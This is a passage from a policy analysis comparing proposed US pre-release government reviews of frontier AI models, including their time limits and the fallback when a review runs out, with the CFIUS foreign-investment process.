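A longer hold would also use up more of the American lead over Chinese models. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, testifying to Congress in April 2026, cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months (about 213 days) since 2023. A 30-day hold would use up 14 percent of that lead in public availability, a 90-day hold 42 percent, and a CFIUS-style case with one refiling, at 195 days, 92 percent. The gap may be smaller now, and it may differ for hacking, but the comparison favors a short hold.

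Chinese developers also face such delays. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that developers there must pass a security assessment and file with a regulator before offering a model to the public, and that more than 700 models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reported in July that Beijing was debating export controls on its best models. But China's reviews are partly about political content, so they may do little to stop a model that is good at hacking.

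The objection is strongest when a foreign developer publishes a comparable model during a hold. If that happened on day 40 of a 90-day review, attackers could use the foreign model while American companies waited another 50 days for a tool that could help them defend themselves. A good rule would let a developer ask for early release once a model of similar ability was freely available. The 2024 bill would have made this difficult, because it measured a model's danger against what a person could do without any model above the bill's threshold, even if such models were already common.

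An article in Just Security suggests requiring all sufficiently capable models, including Chinese open-weight ones, to pass safety tests before entering the American market. Developers would then compete for American business customers on more equal terms. The requirement would not stop a criminal from downloading an untested model from a foreign website.

### How the main proposals use time

The proposals differ most on what happens when the government doesn't finish its review in time. The table compares them with CFIUS, although most were not written to copy or reject it.

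| Proposal | Time limit | If time runs out | Like CFIUS | Unlike CFIUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rasser | 30 days, or 72 hours for an emergency review | Orders lapse | Powers set by statute, graded conditions | Independent agency, full court review |
| Atlantic Council | 30 days for an emergency order | The order expires unless officials have new evidence | Written findings, notice to Congress | Public criteria, one lead evaluator |
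| De Mooy | A fixed maximum | Developer may release | Clearance with conditions | Release by default, right of appeal |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A deadline set by Congress | Developer may release | Mandatory submission for some cases | Evaluator cannot block |
| Sexton | Decisions must be time-bound | Not specified | Power to block, use of secret evidence | Review required for every frontier model |
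| 2024 bill | 90 days | Not specified | Clock starts with an accepted notice | One official decides and must explain |
| Loesel | None required by law | Developer decides | Voluntary participation | No government sign-off |

The 2024 bill's review timeline was the closest to CFIUS's. It allowed 90 days, the same as a CFIUS review and investigation combined, starting when an Under Secretary of Commerce accepted the developer's written notice. After the review, the Under Secretary had five days to report the result. A developer who was denied permission could request a second 90-day review and appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who had another 90 days to decide. Using every step could take about 280 days.

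The bill handled disagreements among agencies differently, by letting the Under Secretary decide alone. Eight agencies, including the NSA and the Energy Department, would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more, giving it their expertise without requiring their consent. This arrangement would have avoided the delays of a committee, but it would also have lost a committee's protection against one official's mistake.

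The bill also appears to have had a serious gap because it did not expressly require developers to wait for the review to finish before releasing a model, though the Secretary could have set timelines by regulation. It required them to test the model and notify the government before release, and it punished anyone who released a model after a prohibition. A developer might have given notice and published the weights the next day. The penalties, up to ten years in prison and $1 million a day, would have done little good if the prohibition came 90 days later.

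**The Atlantic Council's rules** cover models already in public use. Before shutting one down, officials would have to make a written finding of broad, continuing harm and send it to the commerce and intelligence committees of both houses within 48 hours. CFIUS's certifications go to Congress only after a case ends, so this notice would come much sooner. CAISI would evaluate models, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau could restrict one only based on a written CAISI finding. Like Rasser's deadline, the 30-day limit might not have ended the June shutdown sooner, but customers would have known the date by which the order would expire without new evidence.

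De Mooy would limit reviewers to five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited release, a time-limited delay to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named law. If the review period ended without a decision, the developer could release the model unless officials used a separate legal power and gave their reasons. This would pressure the government to decide, which CFIUS's rules do only weakly.

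OpenAI's blueprint, published in June 2026, would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI once it had enough capacity. CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and explain its response. Khan objects that publicity and lawsuits cannot undo a catastrophe. She suggests that a missed deadline should lead to a short extension instead of automatic permission.

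Khan's suggestion seems better for dangerous models, as long as the law allows only one extension. OpenAI's default is easier to accept for a hosted model with modest abilities, because the developer can still withdraw the model.

Ball and Frazier offer the main voluntary alternative. Developers would give CAISI a model two or three weeks before general release, and officials would use the time to warn likely targets and help them repair their systems. Loesel supports this approach. The arrangement needs no new law and gives the President little leverage, but a developer could skip the testing whenever a competitor was about to launch. Ball and Frazier think fear of blame for a preventable attack would deter companies from skipping it. That is plausible for large, well-known developers but less so for a new one trying to catch up.

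### What Congress is considering

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026 and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Under the FRONTIER Act, private auditors would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders after such a report. Sexton points out that neither text requires anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it. Both are therefore closer to CFIUS's power to call in an unfiled deal than to its review of a filed notice.

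The Senate Commerce Committee was also planning to consider frontier AI legislation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published around August. In November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) still described a field with no set rules and no one to enforce them. It proposed published hazard levels, like those for nuclear facilities, and independent examiners working inside AI companies, as they do at large banks. Permanent examiners would already know a developer's systems when a new model was ready, which could shorten the final review.

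Other influential plans also use models other than CFIUS. In July, Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. The White House was reviewing a version of the plan within days, according to a Bloomberg report discussed on a Lawfare podcast. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) said the industry and the administration could soon agree on such a body.

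Anthropic prefers a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed testing. Officials would have a power similar to the President's over foreign deals, but they would use it to enforce a technical standard instead of a judgment about a buyer.
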